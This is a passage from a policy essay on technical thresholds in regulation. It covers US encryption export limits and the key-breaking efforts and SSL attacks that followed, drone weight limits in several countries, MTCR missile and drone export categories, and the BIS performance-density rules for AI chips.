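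A user might have tried to remove the attached field to shut the government out. To prevent this, Lotus designed the recipient's copy of Notes to recalculate the field and not open the message if the field was missing or wrong. Someone would have had to modify the software at both ends to get around the check.

The design answered the main complaint about 40-bit keys, that thieves, and not only intelligence agencies, could break them. It also created a new weakness, because anyone who obtained the government's private key could reduce every international customer's protection to 40 bits. A foreign company that feared American surveillance gained nothing from the design. Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, did not present the design as a model for others. "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution," he said, in remarks that IEEE's *IBM to provide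 Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) reprinted from the Wall Street Journal.

### Who ended up with the weak version

The law placed no limit on encryption sold within the United States, yet many Americans used the export version. Netscape offered a free download, which it limited to 40 bits because foreigners could access it, and a boxed edition that supported 128 bits. The download was much more convenient, and the National Research Council found that far more Americans used it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4, its operating system for businesses, with a 40-bit encryption module worldwide. American customers could install a stronger module, but the council expected that many would not.

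Programming a second version with a longer key was fairly cheap, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more. Because of these costs, and because about half of American information-technology sales were abroad, many firms sold everyone the version that would pass an export review, which the committee called a "lowest common denominator". Buyers gave them little reason to offer stronger encryption. *Encryption*, a report by the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that later became BIS, conceded that few if any customers evaluated the quality of a product's encryption before buying it.

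Americans who bought the strong version still lost its protection when they communicated with someone using the weak one. Microsoft's *Cryptography Export Restrictions*, guidance for companies planning to use Windows 2000, warned that a connection between the two is only as strong as its weaker side. It advised companies to use exportable products only for information of relatively low value.

The harm therefore fell on a different group than with the AI chips. Chinese developers could partly work around the H800's slower link, but people who downloaded a 40-bit browser usually didn't know its key was short, and could only fix the problem by finding another browser. The US government intended foreign offices to have the weaker browsers, whereas it saw chips built to fall just under the limit as a failure of the rule.

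By that measure the controls had some success. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had appreciably slowed the use of encryption around the world, because American products dominated the market and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. Kaufman, whose company opposed the controls, agreed that no encryption system was yet in mass use worldwide. But few Americans encrypted their messages either, though no export rule stopped them, so part of the slow uptake abroad must have had other causes. Major foreign governments, which were among the most valuable targets, used their own ciphers.

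### Breaking 40 bits, then 56

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a member of an internet cryptography mailing list, posted a recording of an encrypted order to Netscape's online shop and challenged readers to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found the key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, after searching slightly more than half the possible keys. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* reports that another group broke the message at almost the same time. When Finney posted a second challenge in August, about 200 volunteers broke it in less than 32 hours.

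Netscape (1996) replied that Doligez had opened only one message. It said 40 bits was enough for consumer credit-card purchases, because the computer time needed to break a message would cost more than the message was worth. It also asked customers to help lobby against the controls. The argument about cost is reasonable for a thief who has to pay for computers, but Doligez had used machines that his and other institutions already owned. In 1992 the president of RSA Data Security, the company that owned RC4, had told Garfinkel that the biggest threat would probably be engineers using their employers' computers at night.

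The cost of breaking a 40-bit key fell quickly in any case. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched Doligez's eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. A year later RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. The message encrypted with the 40-bit key read "This is why you should use a longer key." In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997) announced that he had found the key in three and a half hours with about 250 idle machines at the University of California, Berkeley.

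The longer keys in the contest took weeks or months to break. A group led from Zurich found the 48-bit key in 13 days, using 3,500 computers according to RSA Data Security (1997). Volunteers sharing the work over the internet broke a 56-bit DES key in about 90 days. A different group took about 250 days to break a 56-bit key for another cipher, RC5. The New York Times (1997) pointed out that a key that lasts 250 days is enough for a company hiding its earnings until the next day's announcement, but that Coca-Cola would need a much stronger one for its formula.

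In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for the purpose. The group was somewhat lucky to find the key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. In January 1999 the same machine and a network of volunteers broke another key in just over 22 hours.

The times below compare these efforts using the speeds that Clayton lists. They are for trying every key, so an average search would take half as long. They also assume that each system's speed would be the same for any cipher, which is a simplification because the 1998 machine worked only on DES.

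| System | Keys per second | All 40-bit keys | All 56-bit keys | All 64-bit keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doligez's network, 1995 | 850,000 | 15 days | 2,700 years | 690,000 years |
| Goldberg's network, 1997 | 28 million | 11 hours | 82 years | 21,000 years |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation machine, 1998 | 88.8 billion | 12 seconds | 9.4 days | 6.6 years |

About three years separated the first public break of a 40-bit key from the 56-hour break of a 56-bit one. A forecast based on the steady improvement in ordinary computers would have put the gap at 24 years, assuming that the computing power available for a given sum doubles every 18 months and each of the 16 extra bits therefore adds 18 months. That forecast would have been far too optimistic because attackers recruited thousands of volunteers and then built special hardware, which engineers had been designing on paper since 1977.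 In 1993 Michael Wiener published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key every three and a half hours. Wiener's paper would have been a better guide for a regulator estimating how long a 56-bit limit would last.

A single key length could suit both the intelligence agencies and the users only if it was short enough for the agencies to search but too long for criminals. Suppose a government has a thousand times the computing power of a criminal gang. A thousand is about ten doublings, so the government can search a key ten bits longer than the gang can in the same time. The acceptable limits then lie in a range ten bits wide, which moves up by one bit whenever computing power doubles. A limit that stays at 40 bits will eventually fall below that range. The range also narrows when amateurs pool their machines, as they did in 1997. Lotus had in effect widened it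 to at least 24 bits by giving the government an advantage that did not depend on faster computers.

In 1996, the National Research Council's committee recommended that the government let companies export 56-bit DES easily and raise the threshold periodically as technology evolved, Tech Monitor reported. That year, a group of cryptographers proposed 90-bit keys for protection against major governments. The two figures had different purposes, since the cryptographers wanted keys that no government could break, an outcome American officials were trying to delay.

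### Three changes in just over three years

The Clinton administration raised the limit, at first with a condition. On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted a business plan for developing key recovery. Key recovery lets an authorised third party, such as the police with a warrant, obtain the key to a message. Products that already had it could be exported with keys of any length. The Commerce Department put the policy into force on 30 December and took over most encryption controls from the State Department.

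The government argued that the market would now develop a worldwide key management system that protected commerce and still let investigators read the messages of terrorists and drug smugglers. Leahy (1996), a Democratic senator from Vermont, objected that this put enormous pressure on companies to build key recovery "whether their customers want it or not". He also pointed out that permission to export DES would lapse after two years. The deadline gave the government leverage over companies but was unrelated to how long a 56-bit key would stay secure.

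In September 1998 Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan, and the new regulations followed on 31 December. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, exporters needed only a single technical review and could then sell anywhere except the seven countries Washington listed as supporters of terrorism. The administration also allowed stronger encryption for purposes such as protecting financial and medical records. It said it had consulted industry while still protecting national security and law enforcement. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation had already broken a 56-bit key in under three days, so the government was relaxing controls on a key length already shown to be weak.

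Software companies complained that the controls still sent customers to foreign competitors who faced no such limits. The Bureau of Export Administration counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries but answered that American products were better on the whole and still dominated the market. In the 1998 financial year it approved 1,575 of 1,753 licence applications and denied 13. These licensing figures are of little help in judging the complaint, because they leave out every product that a company weakened before applying or decided not to make. The bureau also acknowledged that some foreign firms cited the American controls in their advertising.

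The administration announced a much larger change in September 1999. After companies and privacy groups criticised the draft, the Commerce Department widened it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The final version, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. It allowed exports of encryption with any key length to companies, individuals and other non-government customers after a technical review, and sales of retail products to foreign governments. Exports to embargoed countries were still prohibited. For mass-market products of up to 64 bits, exporters no longer needed a licence or a special exception.

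Officials said the new policy would serve law enforcement and national security while protecting privacy and electronic commerce. They kept the right to inspect products before sale, to receive reports on some exports afterwards, and to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. For most sales, the customer's identity therefore mattered more than key length. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that industry witnesses were telling Congress at about this time that 128 bits was already the world standard. This suggests that a smaller increase to 64 bits would not have satisfied them.

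The extent to which the key-breaking efforts caused these changes is disputed. Trei (2014), who took part in the efforts, argued in *On 40-bit encryption* that they gave engineers and buyers proof that managers could understand and officials could not deny, though he accepted that the changes had many causes. He was replying to someone who gave more credit to a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who argued that export controls on source code violated his freedom of speech. The order of events only partly fits Trei's account, because the government accepted 56 bits before anyone had publicly broken a key of that length and took more than a year after the 1998 demonstration to drop the limit.

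### Export modes left in web software

By then, the companies that built the web had written the old limits into SSL, later renamed TLS, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to set up secure connections. At the start of each connection, the two sides choose a cipher that both support. In the 1990s the list had to include weak "export" options so that American and foreign products could communicate. Many servers went on accepting those options long after January 2000. According to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), administrators generally thought it safest to support every cipher because an old browser might still need one.

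Researchers disclosed three attacks on these leftovers in 2015 and 2016. The first, FREAK, exploited the 512-bit limit on key exchange. As EKR remembered it, a designer of the third version of SSL thought 512 bits too weak but wanted products to get export approval easily. He therefore let a server keep a strong permanent key to prove its identity and create a temporary 512-bit key for export connections. In 2015 an attacker between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message to request the export option. The server replied with its weak key, which many browsers accepted because of a programming error. The attacker could then work out the secret behind that key. By the time of Clayton's 2001 survey, breaking a 512-bit key of this kind had taken 292 machines and a Cray supercomputer more than five months. Adrian put the cost in the 2010s at about $100.

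Logjam, disclosed two months after FREAK, forced a similar downgrade in another method of key exchange, but the flaw was in the protocol itself and affected every modern browser. Most of the servers involved shared the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do about a week of calculations on that number and then break each connection in under a minute. In March 2016, DROWN used the export ciphers in SSL version 2, which developers had replaced in 1996, to decrypt connections made with modern versions.

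The FREAK shares below come from scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), the Logjam shares from scans by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, and the DROWN shares from scans by Adrian. A browser-trusted server is one whose identity certificate browsers accept without a warning.

| Attack | Disclosed | Browser-trusted web servers affected | Top million websites affected |
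|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 22% | 25% |

The FREAK figures count servers that accepted the export option. The share of traffic at risk was smaller, because a visitor was in danger only if the browser also had the programming error and an attacker could intercept the connection. Most of the affected servers seem to have belonged to content-distribution networks, which deliver pages for many websites. The browser-trusted share may have fallen to 6.5 percent within a week because a few large operators could fix many servers at once. *Attack of the week* (2015), a post on the blog of Matthew Green, who coordinated the disclosure, lists the sites of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA among those at risk.

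DROWN was harder to fix. Only 17 percent of all web servers still supported the obsolete version of SSL, but 33 percent were vulnerable because many organisations used the same key on several machines. An attacker could use an old mail server to decrypt connections to a modern web server that shared its key. Nearly four weeks after the disclosure, 28 percent of all web servers were still vulnerable.

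## Moving or reinterpreting the number: drones and missiles

The 40-bit encryption limit went out of date because computers got faster. Drones have improved quickly too, leaving one limit on them too loose and another too strict. Small drones became so capable that even models under the weight limit worried regulators, so Japan and the United Kingdom lowered the limit. Many large drones now meet a definition that a group of governments wrote in the 1980s for nuclear-capable missiles. The US government thought most of these drones did not belong there, but it could not persuade every other member of the group to amend the definition, so it kept the number and changed how it treated drones above it.

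### Where 250 grams came from

In October 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave a task force of 25 companies and associations less than a month to work out how Americans should register small drones. Its members included DJI, Amazon, Walmart and the airline pilots' association. According to the Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015), the members considered limits on speed, impact energy, flight time and cameras, but chose weight because owners would find it easy to understand.

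They began with the energy of an impact. A British defence ministry study had estimated that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30 percent chance of killing a person it hits on the head. The task force then had to find how heavy a falling drone must be to reach 80 joules. A falling object speeds up until air resistance balances its weight, and from then on its speed *V* is constant:

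*mg* = ½*ρSCV*²

Here *m* is the drone's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *ρ* the density of air, *S* the area the drone presents to the air and *C* its drag coefficient. Kinetic energy is ½*mV*², so at that speed

energy = *m*²*g* / (*ρSC*)

The task force assumed an area of 10 by 20 centimetres, a drag coefficient of 0.3 and air at sea level. With those values, 80 joules corresponds to a drone of about 245 grams falling at 25.6 metres a second. The task force gave the figures as 250 grams and 25 metres a second.

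Energy rises with the square of the mass in this formula, so a modest cut in weight reduces the energy considerably. The table applies the formula to other weights, keeping the task force's assumptions about shape. Heavier drones are usually also bigger, which slows their fall, so the figure for 400 grams is probably too high.

| Weight | Falling speed (metres per second) | Impact energy (joules) |
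|---|---|---|
| 400 g | 32.7 | 214 |
| 250 g | 25.8 | 83 |
| 199 g | 23.0 | 53 |
| 100 g | 16.3 | 13 |

The task force also estimated how often a 250-gram drone would kill somebody. It assumed one failure every 100 flight hours, a town with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre) and a fifth of those people outdoors. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is then

0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

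or about one death in 21 million hours. The task force put the actual risk in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, at 5 × 10⁻⁵, about a thousand times higher, and judged the drone's risk acceptable.

This estimate did little to set the limit at 250 grams. Even if every hit were fatal, the result would be about 300 times lower than the general-aviation figure, and drones much heavier than 250 grams would have passed the same test. Lawfare pointed out that the task force gave no probabilities for other weights. The limit depends on the choice of 80 joules, which DJI's researchers later called an old rule of thumb.

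Stockwell and Schulman of DJI argued in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (2016) that the 250-gram limit was about ten times too low and that one near 2 kilograms would be more realistic. They objected that the injury estimates came from research on shrapnel. They also argued that the pilot's skill and the number of people nearby affect the risk far more than the aircraft does. Population density alone varies about 10,000-fold between New York City and Wyoming. DJI had an obvious interest in a higher limit, and its figure is right only if the injury estimates are very wrong. By the task force's method, a 2-kilogram drone with the same proportions as a 250-gram one would land with about 16 times the energy.

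The task force settled on 250 grams in three days of meetings, for a free registration scheme, but its members disagreed about the number. Some thought it would force people to register toys, others wanted no exemption at all, and some felt they had not had time to check the assumptions. They did agree that the FAA should use 250 grams only for registration, and not for later flight restrictions unless safety required it. Stockwell and Schulman quote this warning without the exception for safety. The number was also on its way to becoming an international standard. Stockwell and Schulman report that within about a year it had appeared in a draft European regulation and in news reports of Canadian and Russian rules.

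### DJI's drones for 250 and 200 grams

When the 249-gram Mavic Mini came out, The Drone Girl (2019), a drone news site, agreed that lighter drones were safer. But it doubted that safety was DJI's only motive, because DJI had also made a 199-gram version just for Japan. Drones under 200 grams did not need the permits that heavier ones needed there to fly at night, near buildings or out of the pilot's sight.

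A DJI representative confirmed that the company had created this version to fit the regulations, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?* DJI Gamora, an administrator on the company's forum, explained that the battery accounted for the difference in weight. The two drones were the same size, but the Japanese one could fly for 18 minutes instead of 30. Losing 40 percent of the flight time is a large sacrifice to save 50 grams, and DJI sold the lighter version only in Japan. It sold very well there, according to DroneXL's *Japan wants stricter rules for mini-drones* (2020), so many customers evidently thought the exemption was worth the shorter flight time.

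Buyers can also accept a weight above 250 grams in exchange for longer flight time. DJI sells a larger battery for some of its Mini drones. On the Mini 4 Pro, it adds more than 40 grams, taking the drone well past 250 grams. For the Mini 5 Pro, the larger battery raises the advertised flight time from 36 minutes to 52. DroneDJ's *Does DJI Mini 5 Pro drone actually weigh under 250 grams?* (2025) predicted that it would push that drone over the limit too, and advised owners to weigh their drone with the battery they planned to use.

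The Mini 5 Pro may exceed the limit even with its standard battery. DJI gives the weight as 249.9 grams, plus or minus 4, so two drones from the same production line could fall on opposite sides of the limit. Earlier models had a margin of about a gram.

The task force had recommended counting the maximum possible weight, including payload. Applied strictly, that definition would put a drone over the limit if it could take off with the heavier battery, even if its owner never bought one. BIS took a similar approach when it covered any chip that someone could program to reach the bandwidth threshold. Swapping a drone's battery takes no expertise, so a rule based on take-off weight relies on owners to know that the swap has changed their legal duties.

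### Japan and the UK choose 100 grams

Japan introduced its 200-gram exemption in 2015, after a drone landed on the roof of the prime minister's office. At the time, lighter drones had weak motors and short range, and people mostly flew them indoors as toys, according to DroneDJ. Within five years, drones under 200 grams could fly far, stay in the air for a long time and remain steady in fairly strong wind. DroneXL, citing the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, reported in December 2020 that the government wanted to lower the limit to 100 grams because of such drones, including the special Mavic Mini. drone.jp's *今後の航空法の方向性*, a Japanese column on aviation law, adds that the spread of small drones had led to accidents.

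The change took effect on 20 June 2022, according to *ドローンのレベル４飛行に係る環境整備* (2022), a presentation by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). Owners of the 199-gram drone lost their exemption from flight permits and also had to register their drones under a new system that began the same day. MLIT specifies that the current rule counts the battery in the weight.

Japan's cut was large enough to make another redesign difficult. If the government had chosen 190 grams, DJI could perhaps have fitted a slightly smaller battery again. Getting to 99 grams would mean removing half the weight of a drone that already flew for only 18 minutes. But the new limit also applied to light drones that had never caused concern. According to the drone.jp column, makers and hobbyists who had worked to get their drones under 200 grams had wasted their effort.

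The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025) gave much the same reason for lowering the 250-gram limit. It accepted that the figure "may have been appropriate in the past" but said many highly capable drones now weighed less. The authority had consulted the public from November 2023 to January 2024 and received 3,499 responses. About 70 percent of those who gave a view opposed requiring a theory test for people who fly lighter drones. Model aircraft flyers, who sent in more than three-quarters of the online responses, were much more hostile than everyone else. The authority went ahead but exempted drones under 100 grams, which it considered a limited risk.

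The rule came into force on 1 January 2026. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimated that it could affect up to 500,000 people. Owners of 249-gram camera drones already had to register in Britain, because the old rule exempted drones under 250 grams only if they were toys or had no camera. Now the person flying one must also pass a free online test. This small added requirement gives manufacturers little reason to redesign their drones.

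The authority also used the 100-gram limit to replace an exemption for toys, which had confused users and police because they could not easily tell whether a drone counted as a toy. Anyone can check the new limit by weighing the drone on a kitchen scale.

### Were the lighter drones a success?

If the aim was to prevent injuries, the weight limits worked. The 199-gram Mavic Mini had the same shape as the 249-gram one, so by the task force's formula it would hit the ground with 36 percent less energy. But the limits probably saved very few lives. Stockwell and Schulman wrote at the end of 2016 that nobody had reported a death from the kinds of small drone then popular, after an estimated tens of millions of flight hours.

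The FAA's task force also wanted registration to teach owners the safety rules and to let officials trace a drone to its owner after an incident. A weight threshold does not serve these purposes, because a 249-gram drone can fly over a prison or into the path of an aircraft as easily as a heavier one, yet its recreational owner need not register it in the United States. The task force had left collisions with aircraft out of its calculation because it had no data on them. In Britain, only 21 percent of drone users could name the 400-foot height limit without a prompt, which suggests that many were flying without knowing the basic rules.

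Weight is thus a fair proxy for injury but a poor one for trespass, spying or ignorance of the law. European regulators addressed part of this problem by also considering whether a drone has a camera. In the European Union, the owner of a 249-gram drone must register if the drone has a camera and is not legally a toy, according to *I bought a DJI Mini (weight 249g) how can I operate it?*, guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. DJI cannot avoid this requirement by reducing a camera drone's weight, because the drone still needs its camera.

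### 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement among 35 governments to restrain exports of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Seven governments announced it in 1987. Its strictest class, Category I, includes complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, according to the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). Members commit to a "strong presumption to deny" such exports, although each government makes its own decisions. They have also agreed not to allow any exports of factories that make Category I systems.

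Like the 2022 chip rule, Category I applies only when two conditions are both met, but an exporter gains more by reducing range than by reducing payload. A rocket or drone that can fly 300 kilometres falls into Category II even if its payload is too small for Category I, according to the regime's handbook, MTCR (2017). Members still exercise restraint with Category II items but have more freedom to approve them. Cutting the payload to 490 kilograms therefore loosens the controls on a missile, while cutting its maximum range to 290 kilometres can take it out of both categories.

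Payload and range also depend on each other. A missile with a lighter warhead accelerates to a higher speed on the same fuel, so it flies further. Take an invented single-stage missile that weighs 1,300 kilograms without fuel or payload and carries 2,580 kilograms of propellant, whose exhaust leaves at 2,000 metres a second. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine burns, its final speed is

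*v* = 2,000 × ln(mass at launch / mass after burning)

and, on a flat Earth, the furthest it can then travel is *v*²/*g*. With a payload of 700 kilograms, the mass falls from 4,580 kilograms to 2,000, the final speed is 1,657 metres a second and the range is 280 kilometres. The table repeats the calculation for lighter payloads, and for a version with 10 percent less propellant.

| Payload | Range with 2,580 kg of propellant | Range with 2,322 kg of propellant |
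|---|---|---|
| 700 kg | 280 km | 242 km |
| 500 kg | 322 km | 280 km |
| 300 kg | 376 km | 328 km |

An exporter could truthfully advertise the original missile as carrying 700 kilograms for 280 kilometres, which seems to fall short of the range condition. But the missile can also carry 500 kilograms for 322 kilometres, so it belongs in Category I. Under the annex, governments should take this trade-off between range and payload into account when they review an export.

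The version with less propellant is below the Category I line because it carries 500 kilograms only 280 kilometres. With a 300-kilogram payload, however, the buyer can hit a target 328 kilometres away. The regime tolerates this in Category II because its payload condition is based on the weight of a nuclear warhead. If the buyer can build a 300-kilogram nuclear warhead, or only wants to use ordinary explosives, the lost payload hardly matters.

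The annex's definition of range rules out some of the easier ways to understate it. Governments must assume full fuel tanks and the most efficient flight path, and must ignore external limits such as radio range. They measure a drone's range as if it flew one way, so a surveillance drone that patrols 200 kilometres from base and returns has a range of at least 400 kilometres. A drone that can stay up all day will easily exceed 300 kilometres under this definition, so its designer can keep it out of Category I only by limiting its payload.

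### Treating slow drones as a lesser category

As large drones became common, more of them met both conditions. Ford (2020), then the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, wrote in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that many of these drones posed nothing like the nuclear threat the regime was meant to address. By generally refusing to sell them, members were leaving a growing market to suppliers such as China, which is not a member and, in his view, chose its customers less carefully. He concluded more generally that even wise standards suffer over time if they depend on fixed technical parameters.

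In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, even if they met the payload and range conditions for Category I. Cruise missiles would stay in Category I. Members discussed the proposal at five technical meetings and two plenaries, and the United States revised it repeatedly, but the regime works by consensus and some governments would not agree. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the 800-kilometre-an-hour threshold for American exports on its own. The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

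In effect, the United States had added a third condition to Category I for drones other than cruise missiles. American officials would now presume against selling such a drone only if it could reach 800 kilometres an hour, as well as carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The change also gave designers a new speed limit to stay under.

Ford maintained that the policy was consistent with the regime because members had promised only a presumption, and presumptions can be overcome. He compared it to the presumption of innocence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because evidence in a trial overcomes the presumption for one defendant, whereas this policy overcame it for a whole class of aircraft on the basis of speed. The regime's guidelines provide for approving Category I exports on "rare occasions". In the policy's favour, officials still had to review each sale and could refuse it,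 and they continued to refuse exports of the means of producing Category I drones.

### From missile to fighter jet

On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports much as it does those of piloted fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department told Congress the change would open new markets. A US official told Reuters that the country would become the leading supplier of drones and no longer leave the market to its Turkish and Chinese rivals.

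The comparison with fighters has some logic. The regime does not cover piloted aircraft, even though a fighter such as the F-16 can carry more than 500 kilograms well beyond 300 kilometres. A government that will sell a country fighters may see little reason to refuse it a slower drone.

Supporters could also point to a large order from Saudi Arabia, which had asked that spring for more than 100 MQ-9s, large armed drones made by the American company General Atomics. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the new policy made the sale possible. The Washington Institute (2025), a think tank, argued that the old interpretation of the regime had kept the best American drones from many partners, while China, Turkey and others supplied drones instead and gained influence.

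Chinese competition is real, but there is less public evidence of it than this argument suggests. The Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China and the United Arab Emirates have exported Category I drones, but an Emirati official told it in 2018 that the country neither made nor sold any. The United States had itself sold such drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy under the old policy. The argument from competition would also justify selling ballistic missiles, since North Korea sells them to anyone who will pay, yet nobody in the debate concludes that members should do the same. The argument works only if the drones are in fact much less dangerous than missiles.

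Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, made the main arms-control objection in a February 2018 speech, before either change. He warned that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise relaxing them later for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, because armies were increasingly using those in ordinary wars too. A government that wants to sell such missiles could now follow the American example and declare that the presumption no longer applies to them.

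It is less clear how much the drones themselves add to the danger. For at least 25 years, some experts have feared that hostile states would turn drones into cruise missiles. The research organisation RAND played down that risk in studies from 2014 and 2018. Others worry that a drone could spread chemical or biological agents. A slow aircraft may do that as well as a fast one, so speed would be a poor guide to the danger. American officials can still refuse a sale if they think the buyer intends to deliver such weapons, or for other reasons. In 2025, according to the Reuters report that Kuramitsu cites, Washington was not supplying large drones to Ukraine because it feared that the technology could fall into enemy hands.

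The United States still wanted to strengthen its drone exports in August 2026, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). In July the manufacturer, GA-ASI (2026), said that close to a dozen countries were operating or had ordered the MQ-9B, a newer version of the drone Saudi Arabia requested. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* put the deals already signed at $12 billion. These totals do not measure the effect of the 2025 policy, because the customers the company names are all American allies (Britain, Germany, Denmark, Belgium and Poland), and the United States had been willing to sell Category I drones to at least two of them before the policy changed. Sales that the old policy had held up, such as those to Saudi Arabia, would be a better measure.

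## Replacing the measure: performance density and the chips designed around it

When large drones exceeded the missile regime's limits, the United States kept the limits and changed how it treated those drones. For AI chips, BIS changed the measure itself. In October 2023 it dropped interconnect bandwidth, which Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 around, and introduced performance density, a chip's computing speed divided by its area. The new rule stopped sales of both chips to China. About three weeks later, analysts reported that Nvidia already had samples of three more chips that fell just below the new limits.

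### Closing the exit and defining speed

On 17 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) released new text for 3A090. The new text covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, however slowly the chip exchanges data, so Nvidia could no longer avoid the control by slowing the link.

One passage in the same document seems to contradict this. A company had asked BIS how to calculate the link's transfer rate, and BIS replied that it was keeping this parameter in the revised 3A090, but the parameter doesn't appear in that entry. BIS may have been referring to 3A991, a separate entry with much lighter controls, which still has a limit of 150 GB/s. CSET concluded that BIS had removed the parameter, and exporters have to follow 3A090 as written in any case.

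BIS also rewrote the measure of speed. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining them, and that the industry had no agreed definition either. BIS considered publishing a guide to the calculation, but after working with its technical advisory committee it put a formula in the rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations in their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Many chips keep the running total in a longer format than the numbers they multiply, so without this rule two firms could have reported different figures for the same work.

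### Why divide by area?

TPP describes a single chip, but developers train large models on thousands of them. BIS feared that Chinese buyers would buy more chips that were each below the limit. Suppose a designer cut the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and a die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer who linked three of them would have as much computing power as one A100.

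BIS could have lowered the TPP limit to 1,600 to cover these smaller chips. CSET points out that this alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. BIS instead added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimetres

Cutting a chip into three equal pieces divides both its speed and its area by three, so its performance density doesn't change. The A100 has a performance density of 6.04, as would each piece. BIS set its main density limit just below that, at 5.92.

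Density also separates new chips from old ones, because newer manufacturing processes fit more computing into each square millimetre. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, calculates both measures for a range of chips. Nvidia's old V100 has a TPP of 2,000 but a density of only 2.45, and stayed outside the controls. Google's TPUv4 has a TPP of 4,400, below the main speed limit, but its density of 7.81 puts it under the strictest controls.

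The definition of performance density makes it harder for a designer to lower the figure by adding unused area. Area counts only if it belongs to a logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind typical of processes at 16 nanometres and below, so attaching cheap, older silicon does not help. According to CSET, Kendler of BIS said in a November 2023 briefing that exporters must exclude separate memory stacks but include memory caches on the logic die.

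An official told reporters that the density limit was meant to stop "chiplet workarounds", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. Chiplets are small dies that a manufacturer joins into a single product. But since 2022, exporters had already been required to count all the chips on one circuit board together. The density limit adds some control over chips that the buyer connects across many boards and servers.

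### The new limits

The revised 3A090 has two paragraphs. For chips in paragraph a, BIS requires a licence and presumes that it will refuse one for China. Paragraph b covers weaker data-centre chips, which exporters may be able to send after notifying BIS. The rule controls any data-centre chip that fits at least one row of the table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
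| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

In 2022 a designer could avoid the controls by keeping a chip outside whichever condition was easier to avoid. Now the designer of a chip with a TPP above 4,800 can avoid them only by making it slower. Below 4,800, lowering the density still works, but it means using more silicon for the same speed or getting less speed from the same silicon. Dividing the TPP by the density limit gives the smallest die area that would keep a data-centre chip out of both paragraphs.

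| TPP | Density must be below | Smallest die (square millimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | No limit | No minimum |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 | 500 to 750, rising with TPP |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 | 1,500 to 3,000, rising with TPP |
| 4,800 or more | No escape | None |

The jump in required die area at a TPP of 2,400 matters most. A chip with a TPP of 2,399 needs a die of about 750 square millimetres, somewhat smaller than the A100's. At 2,400, the required area doubles to 1,500, nearly twice the size of the A100's die. In practice, a company that wants to sell a single-die chip in China without notifying anyone has to keep its TPP below 2,400.

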